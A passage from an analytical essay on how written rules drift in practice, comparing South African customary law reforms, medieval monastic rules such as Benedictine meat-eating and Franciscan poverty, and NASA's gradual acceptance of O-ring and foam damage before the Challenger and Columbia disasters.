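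In *Bhe* (2004), a dead man's father claimed his property under this rule and planned to sell it, which would have left the dead man's daughters and their mother homeless. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down. A 2009 statute confirmed the decision and extended the country's general inheritance law to customary estates. Osman supports equal inheritance but objects that the reform replaced customary law with rules of European origin. Sons and daughters can now inherit equally, but an heir still has no clear legal duty to support the rest of the family.

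The Recognition of Customary Marriages Act of 1998 had a similar effect. It gave wives equal status with their husbands and required both spouses to be at least 18 and to consent. But it describes a couple's property as jointly or separately owned. In customary law, children, siblings and grandparents may have a right to use property that the head of the family only manages. If the courts treat such property as the couple's own, the relatives may lose that right. One of the act's protections requires a man who wants a second wife to get a court to approve a contract about the family's property, but by 2010 a women's legal organization could find only three such contracts.

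Official law can also stop a community from changing its customs. When a chief of the Tsonga-speaking Nwamitwa community died in 1968, his daughter, Phillia Shilubana, could not succeed him because she was a woman, so her uncle took over. By 2001, the royal family, the tribal council and a large public meeting had agreed that she should be the next chief. Her uncle's son went to court, and two courts ruled for him. Ubink quotes the second as saying that custom "allows no leeway for choice" by the family, the council or the community. In 2008, the Constitutional Court overruled them. It said that judges must consider a community's present practice as well as its traditions, and should give effect to the community's changes as far as people's rights allow.

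The distinction between living and official law helps explain what went wrong in the lower courts, but it isn't always clear. When a judge finds that a community now accepts women as chiefs, her ruling becomes official law, and a later court may apply it after the community's views have changed. Himonga and Diallo also distinguish colonial and apartheid texts from newer statutes, and call the marriage act a hybrid because it applies both customary and general law. Living law also isn't necessarily what most people want, since the elders in Kenya who sent unwilling wives back to their husbands were applying it.

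South African courts have had particular trouble with weddings. The marriage act deliberately lists no ceremonies. It requires the families to negotiate the marriage, and the couple to enter into or celebrate it, "in accordance with customary law". In many communities, the bride's family hands her over to her husband's family. If the handover never happened and a spouse later denies the marriage or dies, a court has to decide whether the couple were married.

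Some judges have asked what the two families agreed was necessary for the marriage, while others have relied on earlier rulings. In *Matlala v Dlamini* (2010), the court applied a finding about Xhosa custom, although neither party was Xhosa. Osman describes how a standard list of requirements emerged from such cases: the families take part, they negotiate bridewealth, and the bride's family hands her over. The act had left the requirements open so that each community could follow its own customs. By following precedent, the courts still produced something close to a code.

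*Sengadi v Tsambo* (2018) brought the dispute to wide public attention. Lerato Sengadi said she was the widow of the rapper Jabulani Tsambo, but his father said they had never married because no handing over had taken place. The High Court ruled for her. Critics complained that the judge had ignored precedent. Osman replies that they never asked whether the family and community had themselves dispensed with the ceremony. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the marriage in 2020 and treated the handing over as something families can waive.

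Osman still wants legislation, because communities may take a long time to end discrimination by themselves. She blames careless drafting for some of the gaps that courts have had to fill, and says that poor Black women have mostly borne the cost of the lawsuits. But she accepts the uncertainty about weddings as a result of letting customs vary. A fixed list of required ceremonies would have let Sengadi know in advance whether she was married, but she would have lost her case if the list had included the handing over.

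## Monastic orders that lived under a written rule

Benedictine monks began with a text and had to build a daily life around it, whereas the people who recorded African custom turned an existing practice into a text. Benedict of Nursia, an Italian abbot, wrote his Rule in the sixth century. The monks who follow it today read almost the same words, but monks' practices have changed a great deal over the centuries.

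Benedict's Rule has 73 short chapters. He set the hours of prayer and the penalties for coming late to them, but he left a lot to the abbot, whom the monks had to obey. An abbot could allow more food after heavy work and choose clothes to suit the climate. Benedict listed the psalms for each service, then added that anyone with a better arrangement could use it, as long as the monks sang all 150 every week. He thought monks shouldn't really drink wine, but wrote that nobody could persuade the monks of his day of this, so he asked them to drink in moderation.

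*Back to the Future* (Inauen, Rost and colleagues, 2010), a study of monastic government, argues that this flexible wording helped the Rule last, because houses could adapt to new conditions without giving up the text. The flexibility also let monks change their practice a good deal and still say that they were keeping the Rule.

Each house filled the gaps in the Rule with its own customs, which a novice learned from the older monk in charge of him. These customs differed so much that Emperor Louis the Pious tried to make them uniform. *The cycle of monasticism* (Møller, 2024) recounts how he forced reforms on the monasteries of his realm at three synods in Aachen between 816 and 819. His empire broke up within a generation, and then nobody had the power to impose such reforms. By the late eleventh century, monks at Cluny in Burgundy had written down their customs at length, including the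 hand signs they used to ask for food in silence, and other houses copied these customs. A monk therefore lived by the Rule and by a much longer body of custom, which usually settled what the Rule meant in practice.

### Meat, from the sickbed to the dining room

Benedict forbade the meat of four-footed animals to everyone except sick monks who were very weak, and they had to give it up once they recovered. He didn't mention birds. Some commentators argued that birds were more like fish, because in Genesis God brings both out of the water. The synods at Aachen first allowed poultry only to the sick, then let everyone have it for a few days at Christmas and Easter.

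The exception for the sick was easier to stretch. Monks had their blood let several times a year for their health, and many houses allowed them to recover in the infirmary on better food. In the 1120s, Bernard of Clairvaux, the most famous monk of the new Cistercian order, mocked strong young men who moved into the infirmary for the meat and carried sticks to look ill. Monks could also get round the ban at the abbot's table, because Benedict had told the abbot to eat with guests, who could have meat, and to invite some of the monks when guests were few.

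In the thirteenth century, English monasteries began to set aside a room called the misericord, from the Latin word for mercy. Monks took turns eating meat there while the others kept to the regular diet in the refectory, the main dining hall. They also came to count a freshly cooked joint as meat, but not offal or dishes of chopped, precooked meat, which they could eat in the refectory.

In 1336, Pope Benedict XII issued regulations for the Benedictines that accepted much of this. Outside Advent and the weeks before Easter, monks could eat meat on four days a week, as long as they ate it outside the refectory and at least half of the monks stayed in the refectory each time. If everyone took turns, a healthy monk could have meat twice a week. The pope had been a Cistercian abbot, and in 1335 he was stricter with his old order, withdrawing permissions to eat meat that its monks had collected.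 By the 1480s, the Cistercians could also eat meat, on three days a week.

Nobody ever struck out Benedict's sentence forbidding healthy monks to eat meat, but the practice loosened step by step. Monks could defend almost every step as a reading of the text or as kindness to a brother, and each step began from what the house already did. The question for a healthy monk eventually changed from whether he could eat meat to where and on which days. Diane Vaughan found the same kind of loosening at NASA, where engineers gradually came to accept damaged O-rings.

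The pope's regulations also changed what an inspector would check. He could now count the monks in the refectory and pass a house if half of them were there, although the other half were eating meat, which Benedict's Rule had reserved for the sick. The standard had moved towards what monks were already doing. The regulations still did some good by their own aims, since monks who ate meat every day had to cut back.

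Following the rule to the letter didn't guarantee frugality either. Bernard complained just as strongly about meatless meals at which monks ate course after course of fish and cooks prepared eggs in every way they could think of.

### Why austerity made monks rich

Cluny was founded in Burgundy in 910. Its monks wanted to rid Benedictine life of abuses, and over the next two centuries hundreds of houses came under its abbot. In 1098, monks who thought existing houses had become too comfortable founded Cîteaux, also in Burgundy, and started the Cistercian order. They brought back manual work, built plain churches and kept away from towns. Soon after 1200, the Franciscans and Dominicans in turn set themselves apart from the rich monasteries of their day.

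Møller sees a cycle in which devout monks leave a comfortable house and start a new one under stricter discipline. Their success and reputation bring gifts, and after a couple of generations the community slips back into easier living. Some members find this unbearable and leave to start again. Møller compares this to Ibn Khaldun's fourteenth-century theory that hardy nomads conquer rich cities, grow soft there and fall to new nomads. Møller thinks the monastic cycle ran most freely between 1000 and 1300, when rulers in western Europe were too weak to reform monasteries themselves.

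*The Diffusion, Survival and Legacy of Medieval Consecrated Life* (Sonntag, 2022) discusses Alfred Kieser's work, which gives a further reason why strict monks became rich. The Cistercians organized their farms well, and their rules kept them from spending the income on themselves, so they invested it. The public then thought them greedy. On this account, the monks grew rich because they kept the rules, and the temptation to live comfortably grew with their wealth.

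Møller offers his cycle as a theory and doesn't test it. It fits the orders he chose, but he chose famous orders that began as protests. A test would need to establish when laxity began without relying on the complaints of the people who left, and to include houses that became rich but stayed strict, or became lax but never produced a reformer.

There is better support for his other point, that the reformers created new ways while sincerely believing they were going back to the old ones. The Cistercians wanted to live exactly as Benedict had prescribed, but they refused the child recruits he had accepted, and much of their farming depended on lay brothers, a separate class of members he never mentions. Like the Orthodox Jews who ate more matzah than their grandparents, they departed from the practice around them to follow a text, but did not necessarily end up doing what its author had done.

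### Francis forbids interpretation

Francis of Assisi tried to prevent this kind of loosening. His rule, which the pope approved in 1223, barred his friars from owning anything, including the houses they lived in, and from accepting money. Shortly before he died in 1226, he dictated a Testament in which he told them not to add glosses, or explanatory notes, to the rule or say how its words should be understood. He also forbade them to ask the papal court for privileges.

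The friars soon had to decide whether a man owns a house that somebody else has built for him to live in. They asked Pope Gregory IX, who answered in 1230 that Francis's Testament didn't bind them, because Francis couldn't bind his successors without their consent, and that friars could use things without owning them. In 1245 Innocent IV added that the papacy owned whatever the friars used, unless the donor had kept ownership. Møller credits the whole arrangement to Gregory. Francis had wanted friars to follow the words simply, but like Wittgenstein's pupil, they could do so in good faith and still reach different results.

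Gifts kept coming, and according to Møller the Franciscans built sumptuous churches in Italian cities. Most friars accepted the arrangement. A minority, the Spirituals, said that a friar who lived comfortably on property that technically belonged to the pope was not poor. Pope John XXII sided against them. In 1317 he ordered them to obey their superiors about the cut of their habits and the storing of grain and wine, and in 1318 an inquisitor had four of them burned at Marseille. In 1322 the pope gave up the papacy's ownership of most Franciscan goods, which left the friars owning what they used. A year later he declared it heresy to insist that Christ and the apostles had owned nothing.

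The pope punished the friars who read the rule most literally. The rule, at least as Francis had understood it, supported their reading, but they had no say in who would interpret it.

Later reformers were more cautious. From 1368, small groups of Franciscans in Italian hermitages obtained permission to live more strictly. People called them Observants, after observance, the way a religious house keeps its rule in daily life. Similar movements grew up among the Dominicans and the Benedictines. The Franciscan Observants generally accepted papal rulings on the rule and worked to win the support of popes and princes. In 1517 Pope Leo X gave up trying to hold the order together. He made the Observants its main body, with the right to choose its head, and put the other friars, the Conventuals, under a separate superior. Within about a decade, some Observants decided their own branch was too lax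 and formed the Capuchins.

### Who corrected the monks

Benedict required a newcomer to spend a year as a novice, during which somebody read him the whole Rule three times and told him that he was free to leave. Monks heard it read often afterwards, so that nobody could plead ignorance. They elected their abbot, but if they agreed on a man who would tolerate their faults, Benedict wanted the local bishop, neighbouring abbots or other Christians to step in. He evidently saw that a whole community could go wrong, leaving nobody inside it to object.

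The usual remedy was visitation, an inspection by someone from outside the house. At Cluny the abbot himself was responsible for these inspections. By Sonntag's count, at least 520 houses had ties to Cluny at the beginning of the twelfth century, so an abbot who visited a different one every week would have needed ten years to see them all.

When a Cistercian abbey founded another, its abbot had to visit the daughter house every year. Most daughter houses were free to found others, and the longest chain ran to eight links from Cîteaux. With only these visits, a lax abbot could pass slackness down the chain, as could a master in a line where each corrects by his own practice. Two other arrangements worked against this. The abbots of the four oldest daughter houses inspected Cîteaux, so junior houses corrected the most senior one. Every abbot also had to attend the yearly general chapter at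 Cîteaux, which heard reports, punished misconduct and could remove an abbot.

Distance weakened the Cistercian system of visits and general chapters. According to a complaint of 1259, the abbot of Bellevaux in Burgundy had not visited his daughter house in Greece for ten years. Attendance at the general chapter fell in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, and between 1699 and 1786 the chapter met only eight times. Popes and kings also began to give abbeys to favourites, who took the income and had no spiritual duties. Before the Revolution, only 35 of the 237 Cistercian monasteries in France had an ordinary abbot, although nobody had changed the Rule's section on electing one.

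Inauen and colleagues studied how elections affected Engelberg, a Benedictine abbey in the Swiss Alps that dates from 1120. They read the biographies of its abbots and classed each man as good or bad. Johann Strin, one of the bad abbots, wasted the abbey's fortune in the 1440s and spent more time with women in Lucerne than with his monks. The good abbots held office for 19.4 years on average and the bad ones for 7.5. Outsiders had interfered in the appointment of about a tenth of the good abbots and roughly two-thirds of the bad ones.

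The monks may well have been better judges of a candidate than the politicians who overruled them. But the biographies depend heavily on what people at the abbey recorded, and monks who resented an imposed abbot were unlikely to praise him. The short tenures are also uncertain evidence, because an abbot who lost his post early was likely to be remembered as a failure.

### The order that was never reformed

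According to a well-known saying, the Carthusians have never been reformed because they were never deformed. The order dates from 1084, when Bruno of Cologne and a few companions settled in the mountains near Grenoble. Its monks follow their own statutes instead of Benedict's Rule and spend most of the day alone in their cells.

The saying is true in that no stricter branch ever broke away from the Carthusians, as happened repeatedly among the Benedictines and Franciscans, but the order did change. Sonntag cites research by Aston suggesting that before 1200 the Carthusians accepted only desolate sites, whereas they later settled next to cities and let donors pay for a single cell. They also compiled new statutes in 1271, 1368 and 1509. Their general chapter, which had met regularly since at least 1155, decided almost everything of importance and sent visitors to every house, at first every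 leap year and later every second year. This let it make small corrections all the time, which may be why the order never needed a major reform.

The Carthusians also forbade meat to everyone, including the sick. Benedict had exempted the sick out of mercy, and healthy monks widened that exemption to eat meat themselves. The Carthusians had no exemption to widen, but critics accused them of letting sick monks die for the sake of a rule. Around 1300 the physician Arnold of Villanova wrote a treatise in their defence.

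Selection probably helped too. Few people want to live in near-silence in a cell, and those who do are less likely to press for an easier life. Princes gave the order some very grand buildings, such as the charterhouse at Pavia, but wealth doesn't seem to have had its usual effect. This doesn't fit Møller's cycle well, unless solitude and a strong general chapter can interrupt it.

### How long abbeys lasted

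Rost, Inauen and colleagues (2008), in *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys*, wanted to know whether business corporations could learn from monks. They collected the dates of all 133 Benedictine abbeys for men that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. They ignored the years before 1000 and temporary closures, and counted an abbey that reopened after closing completely as a new one. That gave 150 foundations, which lasted 463 years on average.

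| What happened to the abbey | Number | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Still open | 25 | 287 |
| Closed by outside force | 79 | 568 |
| Closed voluntarily | 6 | 540 |
| Closed through mismanagement | 20 | 387 |
| Became a collegiate church | 11 | 313 |
| Lost its independence, for example in a takeover | 9 | 325 |

Rost and colleagues attribute the last three outcomes, which account for 40 abbeys or about a quarter of the total, to failures inside the monastery. One of these abbeys was the Scottish monastery in Würzburg, which ran out of novices in 1497, reopened, and ran out again in 1547. Rost and colleagues conclude that Benedictine government kept such failures rare, and they credit careful selection, elections and outside visits.

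The quarter is a share of all foundations, and internal failure accounts for about a third of the 125 that closed. Most of the rest closed in the Reformation or when governments seized monasteries around 1803, and nobody knows how many of those would later have failed on their own. The difference in average life is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an abbey had to be old already to be closed in the seizures of 1803. Rost and colleagues have no comparison group of similar houses without elections or visits. Land and powerful patrons could also have kept a badly run abbey open.

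Their own appendix shows that a religious house could survive long after it stopped keeping the Rule. It lists seventeen monasteries that became collegiate churches, whose clergy could own private property. By the appendix's dates, these lasted another 340 years on average. Ellwangen, for example, gave up monastic life in 1460 and continued as a collegiate church until 1802.

Sonntag studied a larger sample of 1,981 Cluniac, Cistercian and Carthusian houses from before 1500. He started from an economic theory that strict religious groups do well because hard rules put off people who only want a comfortable place to live, and those who do join get more out of a life shared with committed companions. He cites a study of 83 nineteenth-century American communes, which found that those that demanded more of their members were less likely to dissolve. If visits kept monks strict, houses that were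 hard to visit should have closed sooner, so Sonntag used the distance between houses as a rough measure of how often visitors came.

Some kinds of visitation appear to have helped houses survive. To his surprise, the Cistercian system, which historians have praised most, did not seem to lower the risk of closure. Straight-line distance is a crude measure of a medieval journey, so he may have missed an effect. Visits might also have made monks more faithful to the Rule without protecting their house from war, debt or a hostile king.

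An earlier study by Finley (2021) tried to measure conduct more directly, using the value of Cistercian land in France at the time of the Revolution. Finley reasoned that monks who escaped inspection would put more into business, and she found that land was worth more where the inspectors, called visitors, had a harder journey to the abbey. Sonntag objects that she misunderstood who visited whom, that the inspection system had largely stopped working by the Revolution, and that visitors had mostly complained about luxury and debt, not investment.

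### Survival and good conduct

Evidence about conduct is easier to get for living monks. Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues (*How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures*, 2015) sent questionnaires to 216 communities of men in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and received 106 usable replies between November 2009 and July 2010. In spring 2010, newspapers in all three countries began reporting sexual abuse of children in Catholic institutions. Fourteen of the 106 communities had serious cases, with enough victims and perpetrators that many members must have known.

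The leaders had rated how much weight visitors gave to finances and how much to rules and spiritual life. Visitors who look into spiritual life join the community for several days and talk to each member alone. Communities where this part of the visit carried more weight relative to finances had fewer abuse cases and other serious breaches of the rules. Inauen and colleagues rightly call these results preliminary, since they rest on few cases and on leaders' accounts of their own inspections. The link may also arise because healthy communities welcome questions about their spiritual life.

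Frequent visits did not reliably protect an order's institutions. Visitors came to the Jesuits about every 1.2 years and to the Benedictines, whose abbeys had lasted for centuries, about every 5.3 years. Institutions of both orders were among the worst affected in the region.

The Franciscan statutes also forbid a visitor to reveal the names of friars about whom he has learned something harmful. Inauen and colleagues see such secrecy as a way to win the trust of the people he questions. That may be right when the fault is skipping prayers, but when it is a crime against a child, the same rule can protect the offender, and the people best placed to correct him are members of his own order.

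### Did monks really decline?

Much of what we know about lax monks comes from people who wanted to reform or replace them. Bernard of Clairvaux belonged to a new order that had to justify its existence and competed with Cluny for recruits and gifts. Reformers also had a motive to exaggerate how pure the beginning had been. Sonntag, following the historian Constance Berman, notes that the Cistercians worked out their principles over several decades rather than starting with a master plan. Visitors' reports are also biased, because visitors came to look for faults. Donors and recruits still flocked to Cluny when it was supposedly in decay.

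Meat is a useful test because the evidence comes from more than the monks' critics. Monks built the separate rooms for eating it, their kitchen accounts record what they bought, and a pope regulated how many could eat it at once. Peter the Venerable, the abbot of Cluny, had defended his monks' customs against the Cistercians, arguing that the Rule left room for charity and for an abbot's judgment. He had no interest in making Cluny look worse than it was, yet he later wrote to his own priors that monks were gathering like kites and vultures wherever they saw kitchen smoke.

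Practice did change, at least on this point, but it did not necessarily decline. A monk in a cold English abbey could fairly say that Benedict was a moderate man who adjusted his demands to what people could bear, as he had with wine. The reformers had a stronger case on poverty and on abbots who never lived in their abbeys, because those changes defeated the purpose of the rule.

The text didn't prevent any of this, but it gave reformers a standard to return to. Suppose that each generation keeps 90 percent of the strictness of the one before, and that a reform comes every four generations. By the first reform, about 66 percent of the original strictness is left. Reformers who have the text can at least aim for the original level. Reformers who have only the memories of the oldest monks, which reach back two generations, can restore 81 percent. The next reform starts its decline from that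 level and can restore only 66 percent, and the fifth can restore at most 35 percent.

Real reformers didn't return so exactly to the original level, as the Cistercians' lay brothers show. They also needed someone powerful to support their reading of the rule. The Spirituals and the Observants both appealed to the rule of Francis, and the main difference in how they fared was that popes came to support the Observants.

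## NASA and the gradual acceptance of damaged O-rings

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. NASA, the American space agency, had kept launching shuttles even though engineers had known for more than four years that hot gas could damage the O-rings that sealed these joints. NASA's engineers measured this departure from the design in thousandths of an inch, so it can be traced more exactly than most monasteries' drift from Benedict's Rule.

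The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how NASA came to accept damaged O-rings. In her account, NASA accepted the damage because nothing bad had followed from it.

### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters. Each was mainly a stack of four steel cases filled with solid fuel. The rim of one case fitted into a groove in the next, and two rubber rings, called O-rings, ran around the joint. Putty protected the rubber from the heat. At ignition, pressure was supposed to push the first, or primary, ring into the gap and seal it. The secondary ring was a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, found in 1986 that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

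In a 1977 test, engineers pressurized a case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing. Thiokol had calculated that the metal parts of the joint would bend towards each other, but they bent apart, by up to 0.052 inches at the primary ring. Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA that managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". His branch chief signed two memos with similar objections, and investigators never found a reply. Thiokol doubted that the movement mattered much. In 1980, NASA classified the joint as having a working backup, but wrote in the same entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the pressure had risen.

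### From the first damage to the last launch

Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes five steps that NASA and Thiokol went through repeatedly. Engineers found a sign of danger, officials formally acknowledged the risk, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew.

The first O-ring damage in flight occurred in November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, when hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Thiokol suspected that holes in the putty were the cause and began testing the putty, but nobody mentioned the damage at the top-level review before the next launch.

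In late 1982, Marshall's managers finally accepted Ray's conclusion that the secondary ring might stop working once the joint opened. They reclassified the joint to show that a leak past the primary ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA required a backup for such a part, so a headquarters official signed a waiver exempting the joint a week before the next flight. He later said that people in the programme had considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had". Several managers still assumed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

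After a flight in February 1984, engineers found damage in two joints, and this time the problem went through all five steps. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held. Based on these figures, officials at the top-level review approved the next launch and accepted that some erosion might occur.

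In January 1985, a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far. Gas got past two primary rings in the joints between the cases, and for the first time one secondary, or backup, ring showed signs of heat. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". The briefing at Marshall was eighteen pages long. The later top-level review used a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature and cited the backup ring as a reason to fly.

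The worst damage came from a flight in April 1985. When Thiokol took apart the joint between a booster's case and its nozzle, it found that the primary ring had never sealed. Gas had removed 0.171 inches of it, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had begun to erode the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped further launches until somebody solved the problem or showed that it wouldn't recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

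That December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problems. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a letter proposing to close the O-ring problem, although he was still working on a solution. When the commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's records listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's last launch. Mulloy said this entry was a mistake.

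### Comparing each flight with the last one

The original design standard was that no hot gas should reach the O-rings. By 1985, reviewers were asking whether the latest damage was within what they had already seen or tested. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that he had dealt with the launch constraint this way, by checking whether new observations fell within "our experience base" and whether the earlier reasons for flying still held.

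Suppose reviewers start with a limit of 100 units of damage and raise it by 5 percent in each of ten decisions. The final limit is 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163 units. A reviewer who rejects any increase of more than 10 percent would approve all ten decisions if he compared each new limit with the previous one. If he compared each with the original limit, he would reject the second, because the total increase would then be 10.25 percent. He applies the same 10 percent rule in both cases, but in the first he has lost the fixed standard that the inspector used in the first section's arithmetic.

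The 0.053 inches of O-ring erosion found in 1981 remained the deepest in any joint between the cases of NASA's recovered boosters, so damage in those joints didn't grow steadily. Reviewers came to accept new kinds of damage as well as larger amounts: first an eroded ring, then gas leaking past a ring, then heat reaching the backup ring, and finally, in the nozzle joint, a primary ring that had failed altogether.

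A limit based on the worst damage so far can also rise when the machine isn't getting worse. If the damage on each flight were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 60 units, the worst damage would average 30 units after one flight and 50 after five. A mild flight doesn't lower the limit. NASA became more lenient with more flights, much as the Orthodox readers who tried to satisfy every book became stricter with more opinions.

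How safe the joint looked depended on which figures were compared. Mulloy testified that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing and that the worst erosion in the joints between the cases had been 0.053 inches, which gave him a safety factor of about two and a half. A member of the commission's staff pointed out that reviewers had relied much of the time on a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches and a test at 0.095, which left a margin of about 5 percent. By the original standard there was no margin, since any erosion meant that the joint wasn't working as designed.

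NASA also accepted damage caused by its own safety check. Before each flight, workers pumped air between the two rings to see whether they leaked. Over the years they raised the test pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, because putty could hide a faulty ring at lower pressures. But the higher pressure made holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rubber. Nozzle joints were damaged on 12 percent of flights when tested at 50 pounds per square inch, 56 percent at 100, and 88 percent at 200. Engineers at both organizations knew about this. They preferred a ring that would probably suffer some damage to one that might not seal at all. The choice was defensible, but it left both faults uncorrected.

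Every safe return also seemed to support the previous decision. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette". Success was weak evidence of safety, because even if one launch in fifty ended in disaster, NASA would have had about a 62 percent chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger's last without losing a shuttle.

### The night before the launch

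On 27 January, the forecast for the next morning was far colder than for any earlier launch. Thirty-four people at three sites discussed it by telephone for two and a half hours. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), about a later shuttle accident, describes how Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. Mulloy objected, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

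The engineers had chosen 53°F as the minimum launch temperature because the coldest earlier launch had taken place at that temperature. This was a poor guide to safety, since gas had got past the primary O-rings on that flight. Even the people who wanted to stop the launch were basing their limit on a flight that NASA had already accepted.

The engineers also had trouble showing that cold mattered, partly because the group looked only at flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights and found a clear pattern in the joints between the cases. Three of the twenty flights with joint temperatures of 66°F or above had damage, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. The higher leak-check pressure can't account for this, because the pattern also appears among the fifteen flights after Marshall had raised the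 pressure in these joints to 200 psi. For those flights, the commission's table shows damage on all four cold flights and only two of the eleven warmer ones.

In a Thiokol bench test reported in June 1985, a compressed O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes. In a booster, the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. But Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who objected, said he couldn't put a number on the danger.

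Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, then voted without the engineers and withdrew the recommendation not to launch. When a Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. At other launches, engineers had to show that it was safe to fly, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F (−1°C) when it took off.

### Conformity or pressure

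Vaughan argues that NASA mostly followed its own rules when it granted waivers. A waiver was an official procedure with its own forms. Engineers presented data, reviewers questioned it, and each level of the hierarchy signed before passing the decision on. People who approved a launch this way had met their colleagues' expectations of a good engineer or manager. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan attributes the Challenger launch to NASA's institutionalized way of making signs of danger seem normal.

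Her argument opposes the simpler explanation that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule and a budget knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. The Field Guide, an online guide to safety research, calls this "amoral calculation". The commission's verdict was closer to this explanation, though it didn't accuse anyone of wanting to take such a gamble. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, but failed to tell senior officials or act promptly.

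There is good evidence that NASA was under pressure over cost and schedule. It chose Thiokol in 1973 largely for its low cost, even though the company's proposal ranked last of four for design and development. Two officials said that the 1983 waiver allowed the next shuttle to fly on time, although the man who signed it denied any connection. But pressure alone doesn't explain why NASA ignored this problem and not others. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, to deal with faulty wiring and with cracked parts that could clearly cause the loss of a shuttle. Managers evidently delayed launches when they thought a danger was serious enough, and they didn't think the O-ring problem was.

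The board's report supports Vaughan, but not independently. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, she wrote most of the chapter that makes this argument.

The Rogers Commission's record also contains facts that fit her account badly. Marshall broke at least one NASA rule by not reporting a launch constraint to the next level of management. Some insiders never accepted the damage as normal. Ray had objected since 1977. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president for engineering of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if a joint between the cases failed as the nozzle joint had. In October, his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the slow repair work with the word "HELP!" Ebeling came to think that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but he told the commission that he had not said so to "the right people."

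Vaughan's account works best for the years before 1985 and for the managers who received short summaries. These managers could sincerely believe the process had dealt with the problem. The account works less well for the last six months, when some engineers said plainly that it hadn't. Pressure probably made managers more receptive to arguments for flying, which let everyone get on with the next launch, than to arguments for stopping, which required a new design. They could act under that pressure for years without ever thinking they were taking a reckless risk.

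### Columbia and the reforms that didn't last

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 81.9 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing. Sally Ride, who served on the inquiries into both shuttle accidents, noticed "echoes" of Challenger. The shuttle's designers hadn't allowed for foam strikes either, but foam kept hitting the shuttle, and NASA came to treat repairing the damaged heat-resistant tiles as routine maintenance.

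In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the shuttle's external tank hit one of the boosters. Managers gave it a lower status than earlier foam losses from the same part of the tank. At the review for the next flight, they repeated old arguments for why foam loss was acceptable. That flight returned safely, and managers didn't discuss the matter at the review for Columbia's last mission. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers saw on film that foam had struck it too. The manager in charge then looked up the earlier reasoning and called it "lousy" in an email.

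Booster engineers had written increasingly worried memos about O-ring damage, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found nothing comparable about foam. In that respect, foam had become more normal than O-ring damage ever was. Broken tiles had been part of the work since before the first launch, which may be why no engineer warned about foam as Boisjoly had about the O-rings.

NASA had made many of the changes the Rogers Commission recommended, and seventeen years and 87 missions had passed without another major accident. The board found that management decisions had gradually undone these reforms. Under pressure to cut costs, NASA moved more work to contractors while reducing the staff who oversaw them. It also cut its own safety staff, expecting contractors to take over those duties.

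The safety office that the commission had wanted still existed, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that it advised and set policy when it should have been responsible for carrying out safety work. The shuttle's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for most of their funding. A monastery would have the same problem if its visitor, or outside inspector, relied on the abbot for his income.

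Other reforms formally remained in place but worked against their purpose. After Challenger, NASA introduced the label "out-of-family" for problems beyond its previous experience, so that they would get more attention. Problems within that experience became "in-family" and got less. Foam had been coming off for years, so it was in-family, which made the danger easier to overlook. The many new boards and procedures also made the system look safe. Because everyone signed the launch reviews, it was hard to hold anyone responsible for them.

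The burden of proof again shifted to the engineers. They wanted military photographs of Columbia in orbit to see whether the wing had a hole. Managers asked them to demonstrate a "mandatory need," which they could hardly do without seeing the damage. The board imagined how things might have gone if a single manager had said, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed."

### Practical drift

NASA changed its standard in official meetings that left minutes, charts and signatures. Practice can also drift without any such meeting, while the written rules stay the same. On 14 April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. Scott Snook, an army officer who studied organizations, examined the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000).

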